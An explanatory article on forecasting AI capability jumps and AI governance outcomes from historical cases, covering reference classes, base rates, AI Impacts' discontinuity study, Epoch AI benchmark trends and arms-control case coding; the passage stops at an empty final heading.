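# Forecasting AI Trajectories and AI Governance from Past Cases

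## What it means to forecast AI from past cases

Forecasting from past cases means estimating how likely a future event is from what happened in similar situations. Insurers set premiums this way, and Britain's transport ministry has used the method to check railway budgets. In artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters use it to predict trajectories, the paths of AI capability, cost or use over time. They also use it to predict governance outcomes, which are datable acts of control or restraint such as a law, a treaty or a firm's decision to pause its work. Advanced AI has a short history, so forecasters draw on the histories of other technologies, firms and states.

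Two questions illustrate forecasting AI trajectories and forecasting AI governance. The capability question is whether the measured ability of AI systems will jump far above its trend within ten years. The treaty question is whether rival states will sign a limit on advanced AI that lets each check whether the others comply. Some researchers would answer such questions by coding many past cases on the same points and counting the results. Others would study a single case closely to learn why it ended as it did.

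On the capability question, a coder would collect measured trends from many technologies and count how many of them jumped, as the research group AI Impacts did in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. If a record has been rising by ten points a year and suddenly gains 100, that is a ten-year jump. Of the 38 trends, 20 (53%) contained a jump of at least ten years. AI Impacts (2015) picked trends that looked likely to contain large jumps, so it offers this share only as a loose upper bound, not as the chance that a given technology will jump. A student of one case might take the atomic bomb, which in 1945 increased explosive energy per kilogram of weapon by a factor of thousands. The student would follow the steps from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first test, work out what the jump depended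 on (a new physical principle, a government willing to spend heavily before it had proof), and look for counterparts in AI.

On the treaty question, a coder would list every attempt by rival states to limit a dangerous technology, including failed ones, and record the same facts about each. If 6 of 40 attempts had ended in a signed limit with inspections (these numbers are invented), the coder would start from an estimate of 15%. A student of one case might choose the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, and read the diplomatic record to learn why the Soviet Union refused it. One obstacle was that the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The student would then ask whether a leader in AI would likewise want to keep its lead until inspections had begun, and whether its rivals would accept that.

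A *case* is one bounded instance of the thing being compared, such as a technology, a trend, a firm, a state, or an attempt at an agreement. A *variable* is a feature that can differ from case to case, such as the number of states negotiating. The *outcome* is the variable the forecaster wants to predict. *Cross-case coding* means using written rules to give every case a value on the same variables, so that different people can count and compare the same things. A *case narrative* traces in detail how the outcome of one past case came about.

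A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the target to supply a starting probability. The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred in that class, expressed as either a share of cases or a yearly rate. In the invented treaty record, 6 of 40 attempts produced agreements, a share of 15%. If the 40 attempts span 80 years, the rate is 6 agreements in 80 years, or about one every 13 years. Forecasters need the share when they know that talks have begun and the yearly rate when they have only a calendar deadline.

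A base rate also depends on how the coder defines the outcome. Among AI Impacts' 38 trends, raising the threshold from ten years of progress to a hundred cuts the number that qualify from 20 to 15. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted events instead of trends and found ten that clearly brought more than a century of progress.

### The inside view and the outside view

The case for starting from a base rate comes from psychology. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) divides a forecaster's information into two kinds. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. People rely on singular information even when it is scant and unreliable.

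Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they remember missing earlier deadlines. Kahneman and Tversky named this error the planning fallacy and explained it partly by the way small risks add up. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent mishaps at 5% each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. A planner who considers them one at a time can dismiss every one and still be late. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long such projects usually take instead of considering the particular mishaps.

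A forecaster can take the *inside view*, which works from the details and plans of the case at hand, or the *outside view*, which works from the record of similar cases. These were earlier called the internal and external approaches. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traced overoptimistic forecasts to the inside view's reliance on plans and scenarios.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the standard illustration, a story from Kahneman's own experience. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members privately guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried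 on and finished eight years later. The expert had known about the other teams all along, but he considered only his own project until someone asked. This is a single anecdote, though, and a participant chose it because it came out so neatly.

Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw singular information away. They proposed a correction that mixes the two sorts:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

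Here ρ is the correlation between such intuitive estimates and what later happens. The forecaster should give the class average if ρ is 0 and keep the intuitive estimate if ρ is 1. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. The editor also expects to pick the better seller in 80% of pairs of books. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives a rough ρ of 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had yet tested the procedure systematically.

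Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, turned the outside view into an administrative procedure called *reference class forecasting*. The forecaster picks a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes and places the new project in it. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used past projects to calculate how much the British transport ministry should add to a project's budget. They estimated that a railway would need an extra 40% to have an even chance of staying within the increased budget, and an extra 57% to have an 80% chance.

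The first practical use of this method came in 2004, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the ministry's figures for past railways to the same base cost. It got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance, both above the promoter's total. Flyvbjerg says such gaps arise because planners deceive themselves and because they deliberately lower their estimates to compete for money. A forecast based on finished projects avoids both problems, provided that whoever chooses the comparison projects has no stake in the result.

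Trams are an easy case because the world has built many railways. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues review the method's later spread in *Reference class forecasting* and still count its validity and limits among the open questions. The think tank Convergence Analysis argues that many questions about existential risk from AI have no clear reference class.

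Kahneman and Tversky granted that some forecasts are "essentially unique", such as the date of a cure for leukaemia. But they also noticed that a change of units can make unlike cases comparable. Development costs in two industries may have nothing in common, but the percentage by which each project went over budget reflects how realistic its planners were. AI Impacts does something similar for the capability question by measuring in years of earlier progress, a unit that applies to any technology with a measured record.

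They also considered the objection that a forecaster who pulls every estimate towards an average will almost never predict an exceptional event. They replied that a fallible forecaster who wants to catch a few exceptions must also raise many false alarms. This is persuasive for book sales, where a false alarm and a missed best-seller cost similar amounts. It is weaker for the capability question, where the exception is the event of interest and missing it might do far more harm than a false alarm. In that case, it is better for the forecaster to report an accurate probability and let the decision-maker weigh the harm from each kind of error. A 5% chance of a large jump may justify expensive preparation without being exaggerated to 50%.

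### Narratives, scenarios and trend lines

A case narrative explains events that took place, while a scenario is a causal story about an imagined future. Anyone who doubts an account of the Baruch Plan can check it against archival documents, which may contradict it. Planners build scenarios by choosing the features of the world that matter most and are least certain, then setting each to a particular value. In an example from Convergence Analysis, combining three arrival times for artificial general intelligence with three levels of difficulty in making it safe yields nine scenarios. Planners use scenarios to test whether a strategy would work in several different futures.

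A reference class includes only things that have happened, so a scenario cannot belong to one, however realistic it seems. This excludes *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in 2025 about how AI might develop. Detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is, as it can with a plan. If a story has eight steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole sequence has about a 17% chance, even though each step looks likely.

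Trend extrapolation, by contrast, needs no other cases. The forecaster extends a measured series from the target itself, such as AI systems' scores on a test over several years. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists this among outside-view methods for estimating when advanced AI will arrive, and like other such methods, it ignores plans and mechanisms. But extrapolation only gives the value to expect if the old rate continues. Forecasters need cross-case coding of many trends to estimate how often such trends break, and a case narrative to explain why a particular one did.

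### Many variables, few cases

It is hard to find out which conditions produce treaties by listing past ones. *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method* (Lijphart, 1971) describes the problem as "many variables, small number of cases". To show that one thing affects another, a researcher has to hold everything else constant. Experimenters do this by assigning subjects to groups at random. Statisticians subdivide the data. For example, to learn whether schooling makes people more politically active, they compare people of the same age, since younger generations have had more schooling. Each subdivision leaves fewer cases in each group, and a researcher who compares whole states soon has none left.

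Suppose the coder records five yes-or-no variables for each of the 40 attempts in the invented list, such as whether a crisis came first or whether the rivals were equally strong. Those variables have 32 possible combinations, so there is barely more than one attempt per combination on average. With a sixth variable there are 64 combinations, more than there are attempts. If all six successful attempts followed a crisis and also involved equally strong rivals, the coder cannot tell which condition mattered, or whether either did.

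Lijphart offers four ways to ease the problem. A researcher can add cases from earlier periods or other countries; merge variables that measure much the same thing; choose cases that are alike in most respects, so that few differences remain to explain; or keep only the theoretically important variables. He points out that adding cases conflicts with keeping them similar. Choosing a reference class involves the same conflict. "All arms control since 1900" gives a steadier but less relevant percentage than "agreements on software between nuclear powers".

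Lijphart wanted explanations, but a forecaster can sometimes do without them. The transport ministry could add 57% to a railway budget without knowing why railways overrun, so long as the next railway resembled the last ones. A forecaster needs an explanation when the new case differs from the past ones in a way that might matter. For example, software is easier to hide than a missile silo. Whether that should lower the 15%, and by how much, depends on why earlier agreements succeeded or failed, which can't be learned from the percentage.

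Lijphart argues that the close study of one case can neither establish a generalisation nor overturn one. He admits breaking this rule himself when he used the stable six-party Netherlands of the interwar years to argue against a theory that linked many parties to instability. He finds single cases most valuable for suggesting new hypotheses and explaining exceptions. A case that departs from a known pattern can reveal a variable that nobody had thought to code.

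### The order of work

The forecaster uses the two procedures in a fixed order. The forecaster first writes the question, with a deadline and a test for what counts as yes, then picks cases by stated rules and codes each one. These codes are used to set a starting probability, either by counting or, where cases are scarce, by structured analogies, a procedure in which experts list and rate similar cases. After setting this probability, the forecaster studies the narrative of one or two cases using process tracing, which tests rival explanations against evidence on the steps between cause and outcome. The forecaster then adjusts the probability up or down based on the findings, and scores the forecast when the deadline passes.

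Forecasters estimate the probability before writing the narrative because of two problems Kahneman and Tversky identified. Knowing one case well makes it hard to see how the others are relevant, and people who start from their own number seldom adjust it enough. A forecaster who has spent a month on the Baruch Plan will find it hard to give the other 39 attempts enough weight. Forecasters who start from the base rate are also prone to adjusting too little, but if they write down the starting figure and the reason for each change, others can at least see whether they did.

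Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Suppose the forecaster starts at 15% on the treaty question and goes down to 10% after studying how hard software is to inspect. If no treaty comes, the score is 0.10², or 0.01, instead of the 0.0225 that 15% would have scored. If one does come, the score is 0.90², or 0.81, instead of 0.7225. The adjustment improves the score a little in the likely case and worsens it more in the unlikely one, so it takes many scored forecasts to learn whether such adjustments help.

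## Writing the question and choosing which past cases count

A Brier score requires an outcome of 1 or 0, so the forecaster must word the question precisely enough for someone to judge later whether the event happened. "Will AI progress jump?" is too vague, because two people could judge the same decade differently just because one had followed the field more closely. Specifying a date, a threshold and a named source of figures prevents most such disagreements.

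A forecaster could base the capability question on the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The index combines many tests into one score for each model. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The question could be, "Before 1 January 2032, will a model beat the previous best score on the index by enough to put it at least two years ahead of a trend of 14 points a year?"

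Suppose the best score is 170 and a new model gets 212 six months later. At 14 points a year, the gain of 42 points is three years of progress. It took half a year, so the model is two and a half years ahead and the answer is yes. If the new model got 198, the gain would be two years of progress, but the model would be only a year and a half ahead and the answer would be no. The question also has to state the rate, because models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year, and at that rate 42 points would be seven years of progress.

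The threshold should leave the answer in some doubt. In other technologies, AI Impacts looks for jumps equal to ten years of progress. On this index, that would be 140 points, which is more than the score of o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. A forecaster who asked about a jump that large could answer "almost certainly not" and learn little from being right.

A question can be ambiguous even when it names its source. Epoch AI gives o1-mini a score of 136.64, with a 90% interval from about 133 to 138, so the question should say that the central estimate counts and on which day to read it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, to illustrate the problem. A better gin might clean more cotton per minute in a laboratory, clean more per worker per day, lower the cost of a dollar's worth of clean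 cotton, or cause fewer injuries. Someone who picks one of these measures must still say whose figures count, for instance any that a researcher can find online within a day.

The treaty question needs the same treatment. One version would be: "Before 1 January 2037, will the United States and China both have signed an agreement that caps the computing power used to train an AI model and lets foreign inspectors check compliance, according to a text that both governments have published?" Under this wording, an agreement that neither legislature ratifies would count, but a secret one would not. Another forecaster could reasonably choose the opposite on both points, as long as they do so before the negotiations begin.

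### What the wording makes a case

The relevant past cases are individual new records if the question is whether a model will jump ahead, but whole technologies if the question is whether AI will ever jump. This choice greatly changes the base rate, even when the history is the same. Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied, 12 (32%) contained at least one jump that was worth a century or more of progress and clearly broke with the earlier trend. But such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points in an average trend, which had about 0.001 of them per year. Someone forecasting the next model should start much nearer to 1.4% than to 32%.

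The same is true of treaties. In the invented record, 6 of 40 attempts (15%) produced an agreement with inspections. If those attempts concerned only 12 technologies, and the six agreements covered five of them, then states eventually agreed on 42% of the technologies. The forecaster should use 15% if the question is about one round of talks, and something closer to 42% if it is about whether AI will ever come under such an agreement.

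Cases can also overlap. According to Grace, four of the ten events that produced the clearest large jumps came from three trends, all about speed across the Atlantic. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, raised both the record for carrying passengers and the record for carrying a bomb, so a coder who treats these as two independent cases counts the same flight twice.

### Four ways to choose cases

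The best basis for a base rate is the whole case universe, meaning every case that meets the written inclusion rules, whatever its outcome. For treaties, the rules might include every attempt since 1900 in which one rival state sent another a written proposal to limit a weapon. A proposal that failed within a week would then count, as would the famous treaties. A universe may be small (one in arms control has 24 technologies), and historians may have recorded successes better than failures, so the forecaster has to search hardest for failed attempts.

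If the universe of cases is too large to study in full, a random sample is the next best thing. If a coder randomly drew 40 of 400 attempts and 6 of those had succeeded, the estimated success rate would be 15%. Chance alone could make that estimate wrong, and the 95% interval would run from about 7% to 29%. The coder must not swap a dull case for a more interesting one after the draw.

A most-similar pair is two attempts that were alike in most respects, perhaps between the same two states in the same decade, but ended differently. Researchers use such pairs to look for causes, since any other difference between the two attempts might explain why the outcomes differed. A pair can't supply a base rate, because the researcher chooses one success and one failure, which fixes the share of successes at 50%.

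Extreme cases, such as the atomic bomb, show what is possible and are often well documented, so they are useful for studying how a jump happened, but they can't be used to estimate how often jumps occur.

Trouble starts when a forecaster picks cases in one of the last two ways and then counts them. This is *selection on the outcome*: choosing cases because the outcome occurred in them, which makes it look more common than it is. Suppose a forecaster builds the treaty list from popular histories of arms control, which cover all six successes but only two of the 34 failures. The list shows six successes in eight attempts, or 75%. The distortion follows a simple rule:

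odds in the list = true odds × k

Here k is how many times more likely a case with the outcome is to enter the list than a case without it. The list includes every success but only one in 17 failures, so k is 17. The true odds of 6 to 34 become 6 to 2 in the list. A longer list drawn from the same histories would have the same bias.

Selecting cases by their outcome also misleads anyone looking for causes. If all six successes followed an international crisis, but so did 28 of the 34 failures, then 6 of the 34 attempts made after a crisis succeeded, or 18%, hardly better than the 15% for all attempts. Someone who studied only the successes could not see this and might conclude that crises produce treaties.

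### Thirty-eight trends that looked likely to jump

AI Impacts wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they tend to happen. It measures a jump as the number of years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years since the last data point. In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is 100 years of progress at the old rate, so subtracting the five years that have passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "large" only if it is at least 100 years, so this one would have counted as large without the subtraction.

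Subtracting the elapsed time also keeps delayed progress from being counted as a sudden jump. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero.

The old rate is partly a matter of judgement. AI Impacts assumed that progress was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and did not search for better-fitting curves. Its researchers kept the old trend as their best guess after a single jump, and adopted a faster one only after two jumps in a row. Sparse or erratic data can show apparent jumps by chance, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls those that did "robust". AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Only 20 were robust, and 14 of those were also large. These 14 occurred in the 12 trends that make up the 32%.

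The 32% figure was calculated carefully, but it can't be read as a base rate because of how AI Impacts chose the trends. It collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. Its researchers then chose what to study partly by how likely a jump seemed and partly by whether they could find data, and they left around fifty suggestions unfinished. They followed no formal selection procedure and expected the result to lean heavily towards large jumps.

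The rule about odds shows how far the true share of trends with large, robust jumps could be below AI Impacts' upper bound. In the 38 trends, the odds of such a jump were 12 to 26. If a trend with a jump was twice as likely to enter the collection as a trend without one, the true share is about 19%. If it was five times as likely, the share is about 8%, and at twenty times it is about 2%. Nobody knows which multiple is right. The upper bound could also be too low, because AI Impacts examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

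### Fifty technologies from a list

A forecaster who wants a true base rate needs a list of cases that somebody compiled for another purpose. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, used Wikipedia's index of articles on the history of technology and recorded whether each entry plausibly contained a discontinuity and how big the discontinuity was. The entries include aviation, radar, condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. Wikipedia's editors presumably were not thinking about sudden progress when they compiled the index, though they may have favoured famous technologies and those of the English-speaking world.

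Sempere concluded that 19 of the 50 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the 50 (24%) as "big", including the transistor, which was only a "maybe". He mostly read the Wikipedia articles and used his judgement, without calculating years of progress. That let him include technologies with no usable data, but it makes his verdicts hard to check. He suspected that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many, and noted that he barely knew the fields of chromatography and bladed weapons.

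To compare his result with AI Impacts' figure, he assumed that a closer investigation would confirm about a third of his big discontinuities as large and robust. That leaves 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%.

A member of the AI Impacts team replied in the comments that the two projects had measured different stages of one filtering process. People first suggest technologies that might have jumped, then take a quick look to narrow these to strong candidates. They then use data to check which candidates really jumped and which of those jumps were large and robust. On this account, 32% is the share of strong candidates that pass every later test, and Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that would become strong candidates. Multiplying the two gives 8%, the figure Sempere had reached.

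The two projects had eight technologies in common. Sempere rated seven of them as plausibly big, and AI Impacts found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Using three in seven (43%) instead of a third would raise the 8% to about 10%. Sempere pointed out that three in eight could also easily occur if the true rate were 32%, so this check can't distinguish between the two rates.

The AI Impacts researcher still thought 8% might be too high because entries such as robotics are whole fields, and a field with many technologies may well contain one jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere then sorted his list by breadth and found big discontinuities in 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries. That is some evidence against the objection, but it rests on five broad cases and seven narrow ones. Sempere also had a reason to think 8% was too low. AI Impacts' robustness test excludes the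 fall in book prices after the printing press because the earlier price data are poor.

For a technology that nobody picked for its jumps, 8% to 10% is therefore a much better starting point than 32%, though it depends on one person's reading of encyclopaedia articles. It also covers a technology's whole history. In a later discussion, another commenter accepted a 24% chance of a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history, but argued that one at a particular point, such as when AI first matches human intelligence, must be less likely. Sempere marked three of the 12 big cases in the database (nuclear weapons, spaceflight and a method of copying DNA) as discontinuities at the technology's beginning. AI is already decades old, so the other nine, or 18% of the list, are closer to its situation.

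### The same history on another measure

Some of Sempere's verdicts depend on which measure he had in mind. He attributed the transistor's possible discontinuity to the MOSFET, the type of transistor that enabled integrated circuits. A commenter objected that the number of computations a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET was invented in 1959. Similarly, petroleum use took off in the 1850s, but that doesn't necessarily mean heating a house suddenly became easier.

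The number and size of the discontinuities a forecaster finds can depend heavily on which curve they fit to the past trend. Assuming linear or exponential growth, AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years in the tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, and six in their displacement, or weight. Fitting a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever faster towards infinity at a fixed date, leaves none in either series. The same change of curve reduces the discontinuity for the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship several times heavier than any before it, from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

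The hyperbola fits the past better, but it would have predicted later ships very badly. It implied ships of unlimited size in the late 1860s, whereas Grace reports that some forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* on many measures. Someone who chooses a curve after seeing the whole series can make almost any jump disappear. The fair test is whether somebody would have chosen that curve using only the data available before the jump.

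Whether a past technology counts as a discontinuity can depend on the metric. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. It found large discontinuities in 11 of the 16 metrics that measured a feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring what the product was for, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day. Engineers can push one feature to an extreme if they are willing to sacrifice others. Grace suggests this explanation for the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells about 25 miles high but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

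A metric can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Aeroplanes became faster year by year after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they managed this in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to make the crossing at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. An AI test that gives credit only for finishing a long task could produce a similar jump.

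### Discontinuities in AI

Only two of AI Impacts' trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. The first was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which rose so smoothly that Grace singles out a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. The second was the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, from which many people date the modern era of AI, did much better than earlier entrants but was only a few years ahead of the previous trend. That trend rested on two years of competition data, so it is weak evidence either way about whether AlexNet was a discontinuity.

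Later researchers have had more data and have mostly asked whether progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to early data on four measures of capability. It then tested how well each curve predicted later results, which guards against choosing a curve in hindsight. Progress had accelerated on the Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, and the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR (the length of task that a model completes half the time). Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models best predicted results on these three measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

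That combination has precedents, as Grace found a discontinuity at one of the changes in 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply. But the evidence for AI comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and laboratories have concentrated their training. The fourth measure, built from unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

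Researchers disagree here about which curve to use, as they did with ships. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's series with curves that level off and forecasts a plateau in the near future. Its authors acknowledge assuming that progress will plateau without major breakthroughs, so the forecast largely restates that assumption. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a different measure, has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Noise makes such disputes slow to settle. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), raising the noise in test scores from half the usual level to four times that level made an acceleration take about four times as long to detect.

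Claims about single models are even more sensitive to wording. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests and puts the model about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. *How good is Mythos?* pools a different set of tests and puts the lead at about 0.75 months. Its strongest evidence against a large jump comes from a test called CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored a little over 80%. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models already score close to the maximum possible, so it could not have shown a large lead. That is a good reason to prefer Epoch AI's estimate, at least for exploiting known weaknesses, the skill most of its tests measure.

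The comparison group can also change the answer. *Claude Mythos #3* reports an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos broke the trend of Anthropic's own models but not the trend across all laboratories, though Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether that analysis was meaningful. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the answer depended on the required success rate. On METR's measure, it was slightly above trend at a 50% success rate, and *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds it exactly or nearly on trend at 80%.

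Even the larger estimate for Mythos is far below ten years, but a year of progress at the old rate is a big step when that rate is already fast. AI could therefore transform an industry in two years without producing a discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale. Someone who cares about the consequences would do better to ask about them directly, for example whether a model will complete a named kind of work by a given date.

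### Deciding in advance what counts as similar

Governance questions can't be measured in a unit such as years of progress, so the forecaster has to say in words what makes a past event similar to the one ahead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) shows one way to do this. MIRI, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how policy-makers had dealt with events partly like the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. MIRI committed beforehand to publishing the whole email exchange, so it could not hide an unwelcome finding.

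MIRI and Sinick listed six features that a useful precedent should share with AGI. The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time, the world has little experience of it, and a good outcome may require difficult global coordination. Preparation may take careful work well in advance. Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would be a global benefit. The table summarizes what MIRI reported about the two cases it compared with all six features.

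| Feature | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable timing | Yes | No, the disease was thousands of years old |
| Little experience | Partly: new in scale, not in kind | Partly: some countries had eliminated it, but nobody had eradicated a disease |
| Global coordination | Partly: the problem was mainly national | Partly: global, but of a different sort |
| Work in advance | Not established | Partly: mostly done before the campaign |
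| Personal incentives | Partly: officials had reputations to protect, but some financiers earned bonuses | Partly: countries wanted to stop paying for vaccination |
| Global stakes | Partly: large, but far below AGI | Yes: about 2 million deaths a year by 1966 |

Sinick thought the financial crisis was similar enough to AI to give a small reason for worry. The crisis hurt many powerful people, yet they failed to foresee and prevent it. He blamed overconfidence, neglect of unlikely disasters and a tendency to see the problem as somebody else's job, all of which could recur with AI. He relied on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder. MIRI thought smallpox was only somewhat analogous to AI and doubted that its eradication was especially relevant.

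The table makes that difference in treatment look less obvious. If we give one point for each "yes" and half a point for each "partly", and leave out the feature that Sinick could not establish, the crisis scores 3 out of 5 (60%) and smallpox scores 3 out of 6 (50%). A cut-off of 55% would include only the crisis, which was a failure, while a cut-off of 50% would also include smallpox, which was a success. A forecaster who sets the cut-off after learning how each case ended can get either result, and might do so without noticing.

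Sinick also excluded geomagnetic storms and climate change, mainly because of their scale. Geomagnetic storms can disable satellites and power grids, but even the highest damage estimate was $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while Americans alone lost about $13 trillion in the financial crisis. He excluded climate change because he expected it to do much less harm than AGI, and expected that harm to fall mostly on poor people rather than policy-makers. This reasoning depends on an assumption about how dangerous AGI would be, so someone who expects less harm from AGI might include climate change.

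MIRI looked at only a few cases and drew no confident conclusion. Its list of cases to study next includes pandemics and recombinant DNA research, which could have gone well or badly. It also includes how often dictators are deposed or assassinated because of their own "unforced errors". To estimate that rate, a forecaster would have to count all dictators over a stated period, including those who kept power, because a list of only fallen dictators would be selected on the outcome.

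In a more careful version of Sinick's procedure, one person would write down the features, their weights and the cut-off before anybody collects cases. A second person would then rate each candidate from a description that stops just before the outcome. Hiding the outcome from the rater is difficult with smallpox, since almost everyone knows how the campaign ended, but easier with obscure cases, which is a good reason to include some.

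## Coding technologies on common variables

Two people rating smallpox against MIRI's six features could easily disagree about what counts as "partly". A *codebook* prevents some of these disagreements by stating what evidence a case needs for each value. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) published the codebook for *Dual Use Deception* alongside their results, so readers can follow their coding step by step.

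Vaynman and Volpe studied how the nature of a technology affects states' chances of agreeing to limit its military use. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so a yes-or-no variable for "dual use" (having both civilian and military applications) would have the same value in nearly every case. It therefore couldn't explain why some technologies are harder to control than others, although people often cite it as the reason. Vaynman and Volpe replaced it with two variables that do differ between cases. *Distinguishability* is how easily other states can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and they call a technology with low integration "niche".

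### Which technologies count

Vaynman and Volpe's cases include every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, which they date from 1760. A weapon injures people or damages equipment, and a platform, such as a warship, carries weapons to their targets. They exclude four kinds of technology that can't be either on their own: components (such as fuel pumps), technologies that enable or enhance weapons (such as electricity and stealth), support technologies (such as the telegraph), and methods of production. Railcars qualify only because armies mounted artillery on them.

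Scholars had no agreed list of military technologies, so Vaynman and Volpe had to build one. A published list of revolutions in warfare left out some well-known weapons, while the US government's lists of critical technologies included almost every modern innovation. They used the full text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to check that their list included everything states had managed to limit. Since this check could not identify technologies that states had tried and failed to limit, they relied on histories of failed negotiations for those.

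The coding covers 24 technologies and 29 episodes. Five technologies (rockets, space technology, biotechnology, firearms and drones) appear twice because their codes changed at some point.

### From evidence to a code

A coder who follows the codebook first defines the technology and dates its development, then codes both variables for each period, and then records every attempt to limit the technology by formal agreement. The coder also checks whether defining the technology differently would have changed the codes.

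To score distinguishability, the coder asks whether a technology's military and civilian versions differ physically, whether developing and producing them requires different equipment, whether states deploy them differently, and how long it would take to convert one into the other. Warships score high because they have armour and large guns that merchant ships lack. Biotechnology scores low, partly because some agents with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic.

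Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how much each extra unit costs, since cheap technologies spread further. Coders rate military and civilian integration separately. Artillery has many military uses but little civilian use beyond avalanche control. Chemical weapons have few military uses, but the chemical industry supplies much of the economy.

Air defence shows how Vaynman and Volpe combine several attributes into one rating. Military systems carry missiles, need more precise radar than air traffic control does, and usually stand near other military equipment, and converting a civilian radar would be slow. All four attributes indicate high distinguishability, so Vaynman and Volpe code it as high. The attributes for integration conflict. Air defences protect almost every kind of military force, and civilians use radar for everything from weather forecasting to wildlife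 conservation, but the military systems are expensive. Vaynman and Volpe code integration as high because they give more weight to the wide use.

That decision is sensible, but another coder might have decided differently, because the codebook has no fixed weights and coders judge the importance of each attribute separately for each technology. Fixed weights would reduce such differences, but they would also produce some absurd codes.

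### Detection and disclosure

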